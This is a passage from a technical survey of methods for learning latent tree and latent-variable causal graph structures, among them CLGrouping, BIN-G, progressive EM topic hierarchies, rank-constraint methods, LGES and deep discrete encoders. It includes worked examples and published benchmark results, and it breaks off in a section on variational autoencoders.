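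Choi and colleagues proved that merging each hidden variable in the latent tree into its closest observed variable produces this tree. In the example, h₁ merges into x₁ and h₂ into x₃, which leaves the chain x₂ – x₁ – x₃ – x₄. CLGrouping reverses the merging. For each variable with more than one neighbour, it applies recursive grouping only to that variable and its neighbours. Applying it to x₁, x₂ and x₃ restores h₁, and applying it to x₃, x₄ and h₁ restores h₂. This version is called CLRG. Another version, CLNJ, replaces recursive grouping with neighbour joining, a standard method for building evolutionary trees.

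With real data, the distances are estimates, and the long ones are unreliable. In a sample of 200, a true correlation of 0.12 could easily be estimated as 0.05 or 0.19, which gives a distance of 3.0 or 1.7 instead of 2.1. The sample versions of these algorithms therefore ignore distances above a threshold, allow small discrepancies in the sibling test, and average several estimates of each distance to a hidden variable.

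Choi and colleagues proved that recursive grouping and CLRG, modified in this way, are consistent, meaning that for any minimal latent tree, the probability of getting the wrong tree goes to zero as the sample grows. For normally distributed variables and for a symmetric class of discrete ones, the estimated distribution also converges to the true one. In other discrete models, the algorithms recover only the tree, and EM has to estimate the probabilities.

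They also showed that if every hidden variable is within a fixed number of links of an observed one, the sample size needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of observed variables. Going from 100 variables to 10,000 would at most double the required sample size. But the formula contains an unspecified constant, so an investigator can't use it to calculate how many records to collect. The proofs also assume that a latent tree generated the data.

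In simulations with about 80 observed variables, the best method depended on the shape of the tree. With two hidden variables, recursive grouping found the exact tree from 1,000 samples in all 200 runs. With a chain of 78 hidden variables, CLGrouping was much more accurate, and CLRG took 0.1 seconds, compared with 10 seconds for recursive grouping. A tree with 25 hidden variables in two layers was the hardest for every method.

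Real data don't usually come from a tree, and extra hidden variables can then fit noise. Choi and colleagues' regularised version of CLGrouping uses BIC to decide when to stop adding them. For each variable in the Chow-Liu tree with more than one neighbour, it works out which hidden variables CLGrouping would add there and calculates the resulting BIC. It makes the change with the highest score, rescores the rest, and stops when none raises the BIC. The Chow-Liu tree limits the number of candidates. To save time, the algorithm also draws random values for the hidden variables it has already added and treats them as data, so later scores are approximate.

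Choi and colleagues applied the unregularised methods to the monthly returns of 84 large US companies from 1990 to 2007. CLNJ did best, with 29 hidden variables and a BIC of −12,294. One hidden variable connected Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile, and another connected technology companies including Microsoft, Apple and IBM. Recursive grouping scored −14,300, worse than the −13,547 of the Chow-Liu tree, which has no hidden variables. Recursive grouping is consistent, but that does not guarantee a good fit to 18 years of monthly data that may not have come from a tree.

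### Merging variables in pairs

Harmeling and Williams built binary trees from the bottom up. Their BIN-G algorithm finds the two variables with the highest mutual information, a measure of dependence that is zero only when the variables are independent. A model that can include the dependence between only one pair of variables fits best with this pair. The algorithm puts a hidden variable behind the pair, fits it by EM with different numbers of states, and keeps the number with the best BIC. The new variable then replaces the pair, and the process repeats. If the best number is one, the hidden variable would explain nothing, so the algorithm stops and returns separate trees.

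Each merge removes one variable from the set, so 100 observed variables need at most 99 merges. A second algorithm, BIN-A, first builds the whole tree using the average mutual information between the observed variables in two groups, then chooses the numbers of states. Both algorithms finish with a round of EM on the whole tree, which improves the probabilities but can't change the structure.

One weakness of the decision about each pair is that BIC penalizes the hidden variable too heavily. BIC counts five parameters for a two-state hidden variable behind two binary variables, compared with two if they are independent, which raises the penalty by 10.4 points with 1,000 records. But the table of joint probabilities has only one more free number than the independence model, so counting effective dimensions would raise the penalty by only 3.5 points.

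The joint distribution of two variables also doesn't determine the probabilities of their hidden parent, so which variable BIN-G merges next can depend on where EM stopped.

Harmeling and Williams compared their algorithms with Zhang's search on ten small datasets by how well the models predicted records left out of the fitting. Their greedy algorithms did best, or tied for best, on four datasets and came close to Zhang's search on all but one of the others. They were also often faster. On eight yes-or-no items about arthritis, BIN-G took 33 seconds and Zhang's search took 230, although Zhang's search was faster on a five-item version.

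They had designed the exception to make binary trees fail. Three coins determine three observed variables, each of which records a different pair of coins, so any two variables share one coin. BIN-G puts a hidden variable behind two of them, and it captures the coin they share. The third variable doesn't record that coin, so it looks unrelated to the hidden variable and the algorithm stops. The resulting model gives each combination of values that can occur a probability of about 1/32, while the true probability is 1/8. Zhang's search found a model that matched the true distribution.

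The insurance data, with 42 variables, were a harder test:

| Method | BIC | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Kočka's search | −51,465 | 121 hours |
| Chow-Liu tree, no hidden variables | −52,183 | 1 second |
| BIN-G | −53,533 | 8 minutes |
| BIN-A | −53,783 | 1.5 minutes |

The result of Zhang's search scored more than 2,000 points higher, though Harmeling and Williams called it "slightly better". Zhang's search ran on older computers, but that can't explain most of the difference in running time. On these data, the Chow-Liu tree also scored higher than both greedy trees, so the hidden variables didn't make up for the restriction to binary merges.

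### Newsgroup postings

On the newsgroup data, Harmeling and Williams's algorithms finished in about an hour and a quarter of an hour. One branch of the BIN-G tree contained "doctor", "patients", "disease", "cancer" and "insurance". Choi and colleagues ran a greedy binary algorithm and their own methods on the same data:

| Method | Hidden variables | BIC | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent class model, 16 states | 1 | −230,925 | 147 |
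| CLNJ | 74 | −232,540 | 25 |
| CLRG | 51 | −232,738 | 20 |
| Greedy binary tree | 98 | −233,952 | 50 |
| CLRG, regularised | 26 | −235,229 | 10 |
| Chow-Liu tree | 0 | −239,677 | 0.1 |
| Recursive grouping | 30 | −240,875 | 15 |

The regularised version of CLRG uses BIC to decide when to stop, yet it ended with a lower BIC than the version that ignores it. It stopped at 26 hidden variables because no single change seemed to improve the score, but the unregularised version's tree, with 51, scored almost 2,500 points higher. When Choi and colleagues fitted the models to half the postings and tested them on the other half, the unregularised version also predicted better, so the additional hidden variables were not just fitting noise. They reasonably defend the smaller tree because it needs less computation and is easier to interpret, but BIC doesn't measure either of these.

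The latent class model had the best score, although its single hidden variable shows little about how the words are related. In the test on half the postings, it had a lower BIC than CLRG and predicted the other half less well.

### Growing a cluster until one hidden variable isn't enough

Zhang's group used BIC to decide which observed variables belong together. Their unidimensionality test compares the best model with one hidden variable to the best model with two. A set of variables passes if

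BIC(two hidden variables) − BIC(one hidden variable) < δ

*Progressive EM for Latent Tree Models and Hierarchical Topic Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) sets δ to 3. The difference in BIC approximates the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' marginal likelihoods, so the test fails only if the data are about 20 times as probable with two hidden variables as with one. This figure is rough because BIC tends to penalise unnecessary hidden variables too heavily, which probably makes the test favour larger clusters.

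Suppose we have 1,000 documents and record only which words appear in each. The algorithm starts with the two words that have the highest mutual information, A and B, and adds C, the word most closely related to either of them. It doesn't test whether these three words need a second hidden variable, because one would be redundant with fewer than four words. A second hidden variable would add two parameters, which raises the penalty by 6.9, so it would have to raise the log-likelihood by more than 9.9 to exceed the threshold of 3.

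The next word is D. If a second hidden variable raises the log-likelihood by 6, the BIC falls by 0.9, so the set passes the test and D joins the cluster. The algorithm then considers E, which is more closely related to C than to any other word in the cluster. It tries only one way of dividing the five words between two hidden variables, with A, B and D on one and C and E on the other. If this raises the log-likelihood by 15, the BIC rises by 8.1 and the test fails. The algorithm keeps A, B and D as a finished cluster and returns C and E to the pool, even though C was one of the first three words.

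Explaining a given amount of leftover dependence raises the log-likelihood in proportion to the number of documents, while the threshold for accepting a second hidden variable hardly changes. With 300,000 documents, the log-likelihood has to rise by 15.6, or about 0.00005 per document, so even a slight departure from local independence can stop a cluster from growing.

### Stacking clusters into topics

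Tengfei Liu and colleagues introduced hierarchical latent tree analysis in 2014 to find topics in collections of documents. The method divides all the words into clusters, gives each cluster one hidden variable with two states, and links the hidden variables in a Chow-Liu tree. It then uses this model to assign each document to the more probable state of each hidden variable. These assignments form a new dataset, with the hidden variables in place of the words. The method clusters the hidden variables to create a second level, and repeats the process until the top level has few enough variables. In an example with 30 words, Chen and colleagues got 11 clusters at the first level and three at the second.

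Each hidden variable divides the documents into two groups, and the group in which its words are more common is the topic. *Latent Tree Models for Hierarchical Topic Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a topic that covers 5% of the documents in a newsgroup collection. The word "space" appears in 58% of these documents and 4% of the others, and "nasa" in 43% and 3%.

The original method ran EM on all the words in each growing cluster, and took 17 hours to process fewer than 2,000 conference papers with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Chen and colleagues looked for a faster alternative in the method of moments, which calculates the probabilities directly from the joint frequencies of three variables.

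The screening example shows how this works. Let P be the matrix of joint probabilities for the first and third tests, and Q the same matrix restricted to people who were positive on the second:

P = [0.29, 0.21; 0.21, 0.29]

Q = [0.185, 0.105; 0.105, 0.105]

The eigenvalues of QP⁻¹ are 0.7 and 0.3, which are the second test's rates of positive results among people with and without the condition. This method takes no iteration, but it is sensitive to sampling error. We expect 37 of the 200 people to be positive on all three tests. If only 33 were, with the totals for single tests and pairs unchanged, the eigenvalues would be 0.57 and −0.07. Chen and colleagues often got negative probabilities like this in practice.

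Progressive EM also works with a few variables at a time, but it estimates their probabilities by EM, which can't produce negative values. To add the word E to a cluster of A, B, C and D, the algorithm takes E and the two words most closely related to it, for example C and D. It then estimates only the probabilities of E given the hidden variable, leaving the others unchanged. Testing for a second hidden variable requires a model with four words. Three words have only eight combinations of presence and absence, and four have 16, so once these are counted, an EM cycle takes no longer for 300,000 documents than for 2,000. After the hierarchy is complete, 50 cycles of EM on the whole model improve its probability estimates.

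Progressive EM cut the processing time for the conference papers from 17 hours to less than four minutes. Processing a collection of 300,000 *New York Times* articles with 10,000 different words took around 11 hours on one desktop computer.

Most other topic models derive from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), in which a topic is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and each document is a mixture of topics. Chen and colleagues compared their own method with two hierarchical versions of LDA, hLDA and nHDP. They report that their method was as fast as nHDP and found substantially better topics and hierarchies than either.

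The latent tree method has restrictions that nHDP doesn't. Each word belongs to one branch of a latent tree, so "program" can't be directly under both a space topic and a computing topic. In nHDP, each topic is a distribution over the vocabulary, so the same word can have a high probability in several topics. A document may also need more than one branch. In *Nested Hierarchical Dirichlet Processes* (2012), a *New York Times* sports article that also covers foreign affairs can draw words from both parts of the tree, and the articles used about 12 topics each. The latent tree method can also assign a document to several topics, but it doesn't account for how often each word appears. However, it learns the shape of the hierarchy from the data, while nHDP users have to specify the number of levels and the number of branches at each node.

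### Decisions that later steps can't undo

EAST can move a variable or delete a hidden one long after adding it, because it scores every change on the whole tree. In the faster methods, most decisions are final. If the unidimensionality test ends a cluster too early, progressive EM never reopens it, and the final cycles of EM adjust only the probabilities.

Errors can also spread from lower levels of the hierarchy to higher ones. When the topic method assigns each document to its most probable state, a document with a 51% probability of belonging to a topic counts the same as one with 99%. The method then uses these assignments as data to build the next level. Incorrect assignments usually make the hidden variables look less closely related than they are, so the upper levels are less reliable than the lower ones.

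The topic method also gives every hidden variable two states, and CLGrouping fixes the number in advance. This makes both methods faster, but neither could find a third state like the one Elidan and colleagues suspected in their tuberculosis data.

Only the distance-based methods have a proof that they find the right tree. Its main assumption is that a latent tree generated the data, which Chen and colleagues consider reasonable for evolutionary trees but not for text or surveys. They argue that when there is no true tree to recover, the best test of a method is how well its models predict new data. They also cite results in which methods designed to fit data, without this assumption, gave better models of real datasets. But Zhang's experiments made clear that good predictions are not proof that the hidden variables are right.

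## 2022–2026: Score-based search beyond trees

A latent tree connects any two variables by a single path, and each observed variable at its edge has only one hidden cause. A tree can't represent a system that breaks either rule, and real systems often break both. How strongly people agree with the statement "I feel comfortable around people" may depend on both how outgoing and how anxious they are. Stress could harm a teacher's work both directly and through exhaustion, which makes two paths between stress and work.

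Without the tree restriction, two hidden variables can directly influence the same observed variables. We can then rotate their loadings without changing any correlation, which makes the graph harder to recover. Since 2022, several research groups have looked for restrictions weaker than a tree that still let them recover the graph. Most of this work assumes a linear model, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus independent noise.

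Wider graphs also have the advantage that arrows from two unconnected variables can meet at a third, which allows a search to recover the direction of some arrows.

### Rank constraints

The tetrad equations are the simplest example of a rank constraint. In the earlier tree, where x₁ and x₂ depend on h₁ and the other two variables on h₂, the correlations of x₁ and x₂ with x₃ and x₄ form the matrix

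[0.20, 0.16; 0.15, 0.12]

The second row is 0.75 times the first, so the matrix has rank one. All the dependence between the two pairs passes through a single hidden variable, so x₁ and x₂ can differ only in how strongly they depend on it. If we pair the variables wrongly, with x₁ and x₃ as rows and x₂ and x₄ as columns, the matrix is [0.48, 0.16; 0.15, 0.20]. Its rows are not multiples of each other, so it has rank two.

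The same reasoning works for larger groups. Suppose six observed variables all depend on two uncorrelated hidden variables, with these loadings:

| Variable | First hidden variable | Second hidden variable |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| x₂ | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| x₄ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| x₅ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| x₆ | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The correlations of the first three variables with the last three are

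[0.36, 0.28, 0.32; 0.35, 0.37, 0.36; 0.28, 0.36, 0.32]

The third column is the average of the other two, so the rank is two instead of three. We still can't recover the loadings, but we can tell that two hidden variables are enough to explain the dependence between the two sets.

In 2022 Biwei Huang and colleagues used tests of such ranks to recover hierarchies of hidden variables. *Score-Based Causal Discovery of Latent Variable Causal Models* (Ng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) restates the conditions this method requires. The method treats hidden variables in groups, and a group of k hidden variables needs at least k + 1 pure children, which are variables with no parents outside the group. The group also needs at least k + 1 other neighbours, and it must block every path between these neighbours and the pure children. With k + 1 variables on each side, the matrix could have rank k + 1, so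 a rank of only k is informative.

The children and neighbours can themselves be hidden, so the upper levels of a hierarchy don't need any observed children. In exchange, the method rules out graphs in which three variables are all linked to one another, and it limits how different groups can share children.

### Many tests, many errors

Like the tetrad equations, rank constraints almost never hold exactly in a sample, so methods based on them use statistical tests. With 15 observed variables, a method might test whether each of the 105 pairs shares a single hidden cause. If the tests were independent and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 65%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but the tests would miss more real differences.

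Each conclusion also affects later tests. If a method wrongly assigns x₁ and x₃ to the same hidden parent, it may use them in place of that parent when inferring how the hidden variables are connected. One mistake at the bottom of the graph can therefore cause several more above it. Ng and colleagues add that the result can depend on the order of the tests.

A score avoids some of these problems because it is computed for the whole graph at once. Most earlier score-based methods looked only for relations among the observed variables. Ng and colleagues name Zhang's latent tree search as the exception, but it has no guarantee.

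### Scoring every graph

Ng and colleagues first considered an idealised score, which rules out any graph that can't reproduce the covariance matrix exactly and ranks the rest by effective dimension, smallest first. This works only with unlimited data, so in their experiments they used BIC with the effective dimension in place of the parameter count.

They calculated this dimension for two kinds of graph. In a one-factor model, each observed variable has one hidden parent and each hidden variable has at least three observed children. The hidden variables can be connected in any way that doesn't form a cycle. The dimension of such a graph is the number of links plus the number of observed variables, with no correction needed.

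In the second kind of graph, which satisfies Huang's conditions, some links are redundant. If two hidden variables have the same parents and children, we can rotate them until one of the loadings is zero, so the graph has one more link than it needs. A group of k such variables has k(k − 1)/2 surplus links. One example from Ng and colleagues has 46 links and observed variables in total, but two pairs of its hidden variables are interchangeable, so its dimension is 44. Counting 44 instead of 46 reduces the BIC penalty by 6.9 points with 1,000 samples. Ng and colleagues proved only that their formula never underestimates the dimension. It matched the rank of the Jacobian matrix in 10,000 simulated examples, and they conjecture that it is exact for the graphs in their search.

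Their search lists every graph that meets the chosen conditions, skips any that is Markov equivalent to one already listed, and computes the BIC of the rest. They acknowledged that the usual justification for BIC may not apply because these models have hidden variables. They used it anyway because the idealised score may do badly in finite samples, and were surprised by how well it worked.

The table compares the results with those of Huang's rank tests. The F1 score combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links that the method found. A perfect score is 1.

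| Kind of graph | N | Exact search with BIC | Rank tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-factor | 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| One-factor | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| One-factor | 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Hierarchical | 100 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Hierarchical | 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Hierarchical | 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

Each figure is an average over 12 datasets. FOFC, another method that uses statistical tests, scored 0.90 on the one-factor graphs with 100 samples, although it failed with an error on four of the 12 datasets. So tests don't always do as badly in small samples as they do in the last column.

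These results are good evidence that BIC can work on small graphs when the true graph meets the conditions the search assumes, as it always did here. Those conditions rule out many wrong answers before BIC is applied. For example, the one-factor search excludes any spurious hidden variable with only two observed children. Ng and colleagues left the theoretical justification of BIC in these settings to future work.

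The exact search is also slow. On 16 processors, it took about 9 minutes for one-factor models with 10 observed variables and 45 minutes with 11. Ng and colleagues therefore tried a version for one-factor models that gives each possible link an adjustable switch and optimises the switches and loadings together. This version was nearly as accurate as the exact search, and each run took about 14 minutes with 10 variables and 15 minutes with 11. The optimisation can end in a poor solution, so they ran it from 10 starting points.

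### Best likelihood, smallest dimension

In *Score-Based Greedy Search for Structure Identification of Partially Observed Causal Models*, Dong, Ng and colleagues (2025) replaced the exhaustive list with a greedy search called Latent variable Greedy Equivalence Search (LGES).

Its theoretical basis is a theorem about the equations, such as rank constraints, that a graph imposes on the covariance matrix. By this theorem, if a graph has the smallest dimension of all those that reach the highest possible likelihood with unlimited data, it imposes exactly the same equations as the true graph.

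The proof assumes generalized faithfulness, which means that the true covariance matrix satisfies one of these equations only if the true graph forces it, whatever the strengths of the links. Suppose a graph has the smallest dimension among those with the highest likelihood. It can reproduce the true covariance matrix, so that matrix satisfies every equation the graph forces. By faithfulness, the true graph forces these equations too. If the true graph forced any others, it would have a smaller dimension than the chosen graph, which is a contradiction. The two graphs therefore force the same equations.

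But very different graphs can force the same equations. For example, we can always add another hidden variable without changing any of them, so the number of such graphs is infinite. To narrow this down, Dong and colleagues introduced the generalized N factor model. In this model all the observed variables are effects of hidden ones, and the hidden variables form groups that meet three conditions:

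- A group of k hidden variables has at least 2k observed children whose parents are exactly the members of that group.
- If a variable causes one member of a group, it causes all of them, and if one member causes a variable, they all do.
- Members of the same group have no links between them.

Other observed variables can depend on several groups, and the links between groups can form any pattern without a cycle. Dong and colleagues proved that if two graphs of this kind impose the same equations, they belong to the same Markov equivalence class, meaning that they have the same links and the same places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet at a third.

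The requirement of 2k children comes from the need to tell whether one group lies between two others. Suppose h₁ has a child x₁, h₂ has children x₃ and x₄, and h₃ has a child x₅. Let r₁₂, r₁₃ and r₂₃ be the correlations between the hidden variables. If h₂ accounts for all the dependence between h₁ and h₃, then r₁₃ = r₁₂r₂₃. We can't observe these correlations, but we can calculate the determinant of the matrix with rows x₁ and x₃ and columns x₅ and x₄:

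a₁a₃a₄a₅ (r₁₃ − r₁₂r₂₃)

Here a₁, a₃, a₄ and a₅ are the loadings. The determinant is zero exactly when h₂ separates h₁ from h₃. The calculation uses one child of h₂ as a row and another as a column. If h₂ had only one child, we would have to use it for both, and the matrix would then contain that child's variance, which includes its noise. A group of k hidden variables needs k children for the rows and k for the columns, or 2k in all.

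### Searching by deletion

Even with these restrictions, there are more than 300 million possible graphs for 10 observed variables and about 20 trillion for 11. LGES therefore starts with a graph that has too many links and deletes some of them. With n observed variables, the starting graph has n/2 hidden variables, rounded down. All the hidden variables are linked to one another, and each has an arrow to every observed variable. If the true graph is a generalized N factor model, the starting graph contains all of its links, so it can fit the data at least as well.

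Suppose we have six observed variables, with x₁ and x₂ depending on h₁, x₃ and x₄ on h₂, and x₅ and x₆ on h₃. The starting graph has an arrow from each of the three hidden variables to every observed variable, 18 in total.

The first phase finds the parents of the observed variables. For each of the 15 pairs, it deletes all the arrows to that pair except those from one hidden variable. For x₁ and x₂, the smaller graph still fits, because one hidden variable explains their dependence on everything else. For x₁ and x₃, the likelihood falls. Only the three correct pairs pass, and each gets its own hidden variable.

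The algorithm then looks for larger groups. It takes the remaining observed variables three at a time and tries giving them two new hidden parents, then four at a time with three new parents, and so on. It merges any two passing sets that share a variable. It also checks whether combinations of the hidden variables it has already found can explain any of the remaining observed variables, which is how one questionnaire item can end up with several causes. At the end of the phase, it removes any hidden variables it hasn't assigned to a group.

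The second phase works out how the groups are connected. It tries deleting the links between two groups, with different directions for the links to their common neighbours. Suppose it deletes the link between h₁ and h₃ in the example. If h₁ and h₃ both have arrows to h₂, their correlation r₁₃ must be 0. With any other arrow directions, r₁₃ must equal r₁₂r₂₃, which is 0.30 if r₁₂ is 0.5 and r₂₃ is 0.6. At each step, the algorithm makes the deletion that leaves the highest likelihood, and it stops when every remaining deletion would make the fit much worse.

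The second phase is based on Greedy Equivalence Search (GES), which David Chickering published in 2002 for data without hidden variables. GES uses BIC, but LGES uses a fixed tolerance on the change in average log-likelihood per sample:

δ = 0.25 ln(N)/N

With 1,000 samples, the total log-likelihood can therefore fall by up to 1.73. In GES, each deletion removes one parameter, so BIC would accept a fall of up to 3.45. A deletion in LGES can remove several parameters, and BIC would then allow a larger fall, but LGES keeps the same tolerance. This means LGES doesn't have to calculate the dimension of each graph, which nobody knows how to do in general, but sampling noise may lead it to reject a correct deletion that removes many parameters.

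As with BIC, when the sample is large enough, any wrong deletion lowers the likelihood by more than the tolerance allows. Dong and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, LGES finds the correct Markov equivalence class, apart from the names of the hidden variables. Unlike Zhang's search, it can't stop at a local optimum in this limit, because whenever the current graph has links that the true one doesn't, some deletion preserves the best likelihood.

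### Results on simulated data

Dong and colleagues tested LGES on 20 randomly generated graphs, with an average of 20 variables, five of them hidden. They drew the strength of each link at random from between −5 and 5. One of the methods in the comparison, RLCD, is an earlier method from the same group that uses rank tests. The table gives F1 scores for the links, ignoring their direction:

| N | LGES | RLCD | FOFC |
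|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

LGES's advantage over RLCD is large in small samples and shrinks as N grows. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of statistical tests in small samples. They also argue that LGES needs fewer steps, because one comparison of likelihoods can check several equations together. However, FOFC also relies on tests, and it came close to LGES with 100 samples. A second measure counts the changes needed to turn the result into the correct equivalence class. On this measure the two were about level at 100 samples, with 20.8 changes for FOFC and 20.9 for LGES. With 1,000 samples LGES was clearly better, needing 8.8 changes compared with 16.1 for FOFC and 11.2 for RLCD.

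LGES can still accumulate errors, because it makes many comparisons against a threshold, as test-based methods do, and never restores a link it has deleted. The choice of tolerance mattered little in the experiments, though, where values between 0.0005 and 0.01 gave F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.82.

The greedy search, LGES, was also nearly as accurate as the exact search and much faster. With seven observed variables, LGES scored 0.88 in 14 seconds and the exact search scored 0.89 in an hour and a half. With eight, LGES took 17 seconds and the exact search took more than 100 hours. For graphs with 20 variables, LGES took about a minute.

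### Personality questionnaires

Dong and colleagues also ran LGES on responses from 19,719 people to a personality questionnaire. The questionnaire has 10 questions on each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They used the first five questions for each trait. LGES connected every question to a hidden variable that matched its intended trait, without information about which questions belonged together. It also gave some questions extra causes. For example, "I feel comfortable around people" depended on the hidden variables for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism.

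To check the result, the researchers compared its fit with that of a standard model from 1993. On one measure, the comparative fit index, LGES scored 0.87 and the standard model scored 0.77. The index is 0 for a model with no correlations and 1 for a perfect fit. On data about burnout among 599 teachers, LGES scored 0.88, while two published models scored 0.75 and 0.86.

This comparison gives LGES an advantage, because Dong and colleagues measured its fit on the same data it used to choose its graphs, and they report no test on new respondents. Many researchers also want an index of at least 0.90, which LGES didn't reach on either dataset. The recovery of the five traits is more convincing, since the algorithm had no information about how psychologists had grouped the questions. But this evidence can't show whether the extra links reflect causation or just similar wording.

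### When the assumptions fail

The guarantee for LGES depends on three main assumptions: linear relations, faithfulness and enough observed children.

The linearity assumption seems to matter least when the departure from it is mild. Dong and colleagues made the relations slightly nonlinear by multiplying negative values by 0.8. With 1,000 samples, the F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.71, still ahead of the next best method at 0.65. Replacing normally distributed noise with uniform noise lowered the score only from 0.82 to 0.79, as expected, because the equations come from linearity and not from the shape of the noise. Neither test covers a strong nonlinear effect, such as a hidden variable that matters only when another one is present, and there is no guarantee for these cases.

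Faithfulness fails when two effects cancel. Suppose h₁ has an effect of 0.5 on h₂, which has an effect of 0.6 on h₃, and h₁ also has a direct effect of −0.3 on h₃. The indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 cancels the direct effect, so h₁ and h₃ are uncorrelated. The graph h₁ → h₂ ← h₃ then fits perfectly and has a smaller dimension than the true graph. LGES would choose it, even though it omits the link between h₁ and h₃ and reverses the arrow between h₂ and h₃.

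Exact cancellation has measure zero, but near-cancellation can cause the same error. If the direct effect is −0.25, the correlation between h₁ and h₃ is 0.05. Even if we could observe both variables, leaving out the link would reduce the expected log-likelihood by only 1.25 with 1,000 samples. LGES allows a loss of 1.73, so it would tend to delete the link. With 10,000 samples, the loss could be as much as 12.5, compared with an allowance of 2.3, so LGES could find the link if the observed variables measured h₁ and h₃ well enough.

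The most restrictive assumption is that every group in a generalized N factor model must have observed children of its own, so a hidden variable can't have only hidden children. This excludes the upper levels of the topic hierarchies that Chen and colleagues built, as well as most evolutionary trees. LGES can therefore recover many graphs that a latent tree can't represent, but it can't recover every latent tree. Dong and colleagues defend the trade-off by pointing out that investigators can often collect more measurements but can't choose how the hidden variables are related.

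### Layers of binary hidden variables

In *Deep Discrete Encoders*, Lee and Gu (2025) developed a model for hierarchies of binary hidden variables, such as the presence of a disease or topic. The variables form layers, and a variable can have several parents in the layer above. A weighted sum of the parents' values determines the probability that the variable is 1. The observed variables can be binary values, counts or continuous measurements.

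Lee and Gu used this model to find a hierarchy of topics from word counts in a collection of newsgroup postings. One hidden variable, which they labelled "tech", had "graphics" and "space" among its children. Unlike the latent tree method for topics, the model uses how often each word appears and can place a word under several topics.

Lee and Gu proved that if the number of hidden variables in each layer is known, the exact distribution of the data determines both the links and the weights under two conditions. First, every hidden variable must have at least two pure children in the layer below. Second, any two different combinations of values in a layer must have different effects on at least one variable outside these pairs. A third pure child for each hidden variable is enough to satisfy the second condition.

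Generic identifiability, which allows exceptions of measure zero, doesn't require pure children, but we must be able to divide the variables in the lower layer into three groups. In each of the first two groups, we must be able to match every hidden variable to a different child, with no variables left over. In the third, every hidden variable needs at least one child, but several can share one. This resembles the three views that Allman and colleagues used, and the proof also relies on the uniqueness of tensor decompositions. A layer of K hidden variables then needs at least 2K + 1 variables below it, so 30 hidden variables need at least 61 observed ones.

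The proof works upwards from the data. Once the data determine the distribution of the first hidden layer, we can treat that layer as observed and apply the same argument to the next. But estimates from a sample aren't exact, so errors in the lower layers can affect the upper ones.

Lee and Gu estimate the model by maximum likelihood, with a penalty that sets weak links to zero. They prove that this recovers the correct links as the sample grows, if we know the number of hidden variables in each layer and the Fisher information matrix is invertible at the true parameters. Surplus hidden variables would make this matrix singular, so the theorem doesn't help us choose the size of each layer.

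An information criterion could compare models of different sizes, but there are many possible sets of links. With 100 observed and 30 hidden variables, there are 3,000 possible links between a hidden variable and an observed one, and 4.5 billion ways to choose just three. The best of so many models may fit well by chance. Extended BIC allows for this by adding to the usual penalty a multiple of the logarithm of the number of models of the same size.

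Any such criterion also requires fitting a model for each candidate. Comparing up to 30 variables in the first layer and up to 10 in the second would take 300 fits, and Lee and Gu warn that the likelihood of these models can have exponentially many local maxima. A spectral-ratio estimator requires much less computation. It compares successive singular values of the data matrix, which measure how much variation lies along each of its main directions. If these are 90, 70, 55, 12 and 11, the third is 4.6 times the fourth, while each of the others is at most 1.3 times the next, so the estimate is three hidden variables. Lee and Gu's fitting method already begins with a singular value decomposition of the data, so calculating these ratios would add almost no computation. But a hidden variable that affects only a few observed ones may add a singular value too small to stand out.

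### Searching over estimated hidden variables

Lee and Gu's layered model does not allow links between hidden variables at the same level. In *Discrete Causal Representation Learning*, Zhang, Wang and Gu (2026) allow the binary hidden variables to form any directed graph without cycles.

Their conditions for generic identifiability again divide the observed variables into three groups. They also require that no hidden variable's children can all be children of another hidden variable. For example, if every test question that required multiplication also required addition, the data might not be enough to distinguish the two skills. Another condition, on the direction of the effects, prevents us from swapping the meanings of 0 and 1. K binary hidden variables require at least 2K + 1 observed variables. This matches the rule from Allman and colleagues for binary items if we treat each of the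 2^K combinations of hidden values as a class.

The method first estimates the probability of every combination of hidden values, along with the links between hidden and observed variables. It then draws a new dataset from these probabilities, in which each record gives a value for every hidden variable. Finally, it runs GES on this dataset to find the links between the hidden variables.

This order avoids one of the difficulties with BIC. In the third stage all the variables have values, so the search compares networks without hidden variables, for which the usual derivation of BIC holds. But the records come from an estimated distribution, and drawing more records doesn't add information about the real distribution.

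Suppose two hidden variables are independent, but their estimated correlation is 0.03 because the original sample had only 1,000 people. If we draw 1,000 new records, a link between the two variables raises the log-likelihood by about 0.45 on average, well below BIC's penalty of 3.45. If we draw 100,000, the link raises it by about 45, while the penalty is only 5.8, so the search would accept a link that doesn't exist. The number of new records therefore can't grow too quickly relative to the original sample. Zhang and colleagues proved that with a suitable number of new records, the procedure recovers the Markov equivalence class of the true graph as the original sample grows.

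The investigator has to supply the number of hidden variables before the first stage. GES then uses the score to determine how these variables are connected, but it can't add a missing one or remove one that doesn't belong.

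## 2018–2026: Choosing the number of latent features in neural activations

The searches described so far all used fixed data. *Learning Latent Superstructures in Variational Autoencoders for Deep Multidimensional Clustering* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) ran a BIC search on numbers computed by a neural network that was still being trained. Later methods look for features in finished networks, whose activations no longer change. But researchers can easily collect 100 million activations, and with that much data BIC's penalty per activation is tiny.

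### A latent tree on top of an autoencoder

Like a sparse autoencoder, a variational autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder, but its encoder compresses each input into a short list of numbers, called the code. Training also pushes the codes towards a chosen distribution, usually a single bell curve.

Li and colleagues used a latent tree instead. Its leaves are the entries of the code, and each discrete hidden variable above them divides the data into clusters. Different hidden variables can depend on different entries, so the tree can cluster the same data in several ways at once. For example, one variable might group students by their grades and another by their activities outside class.

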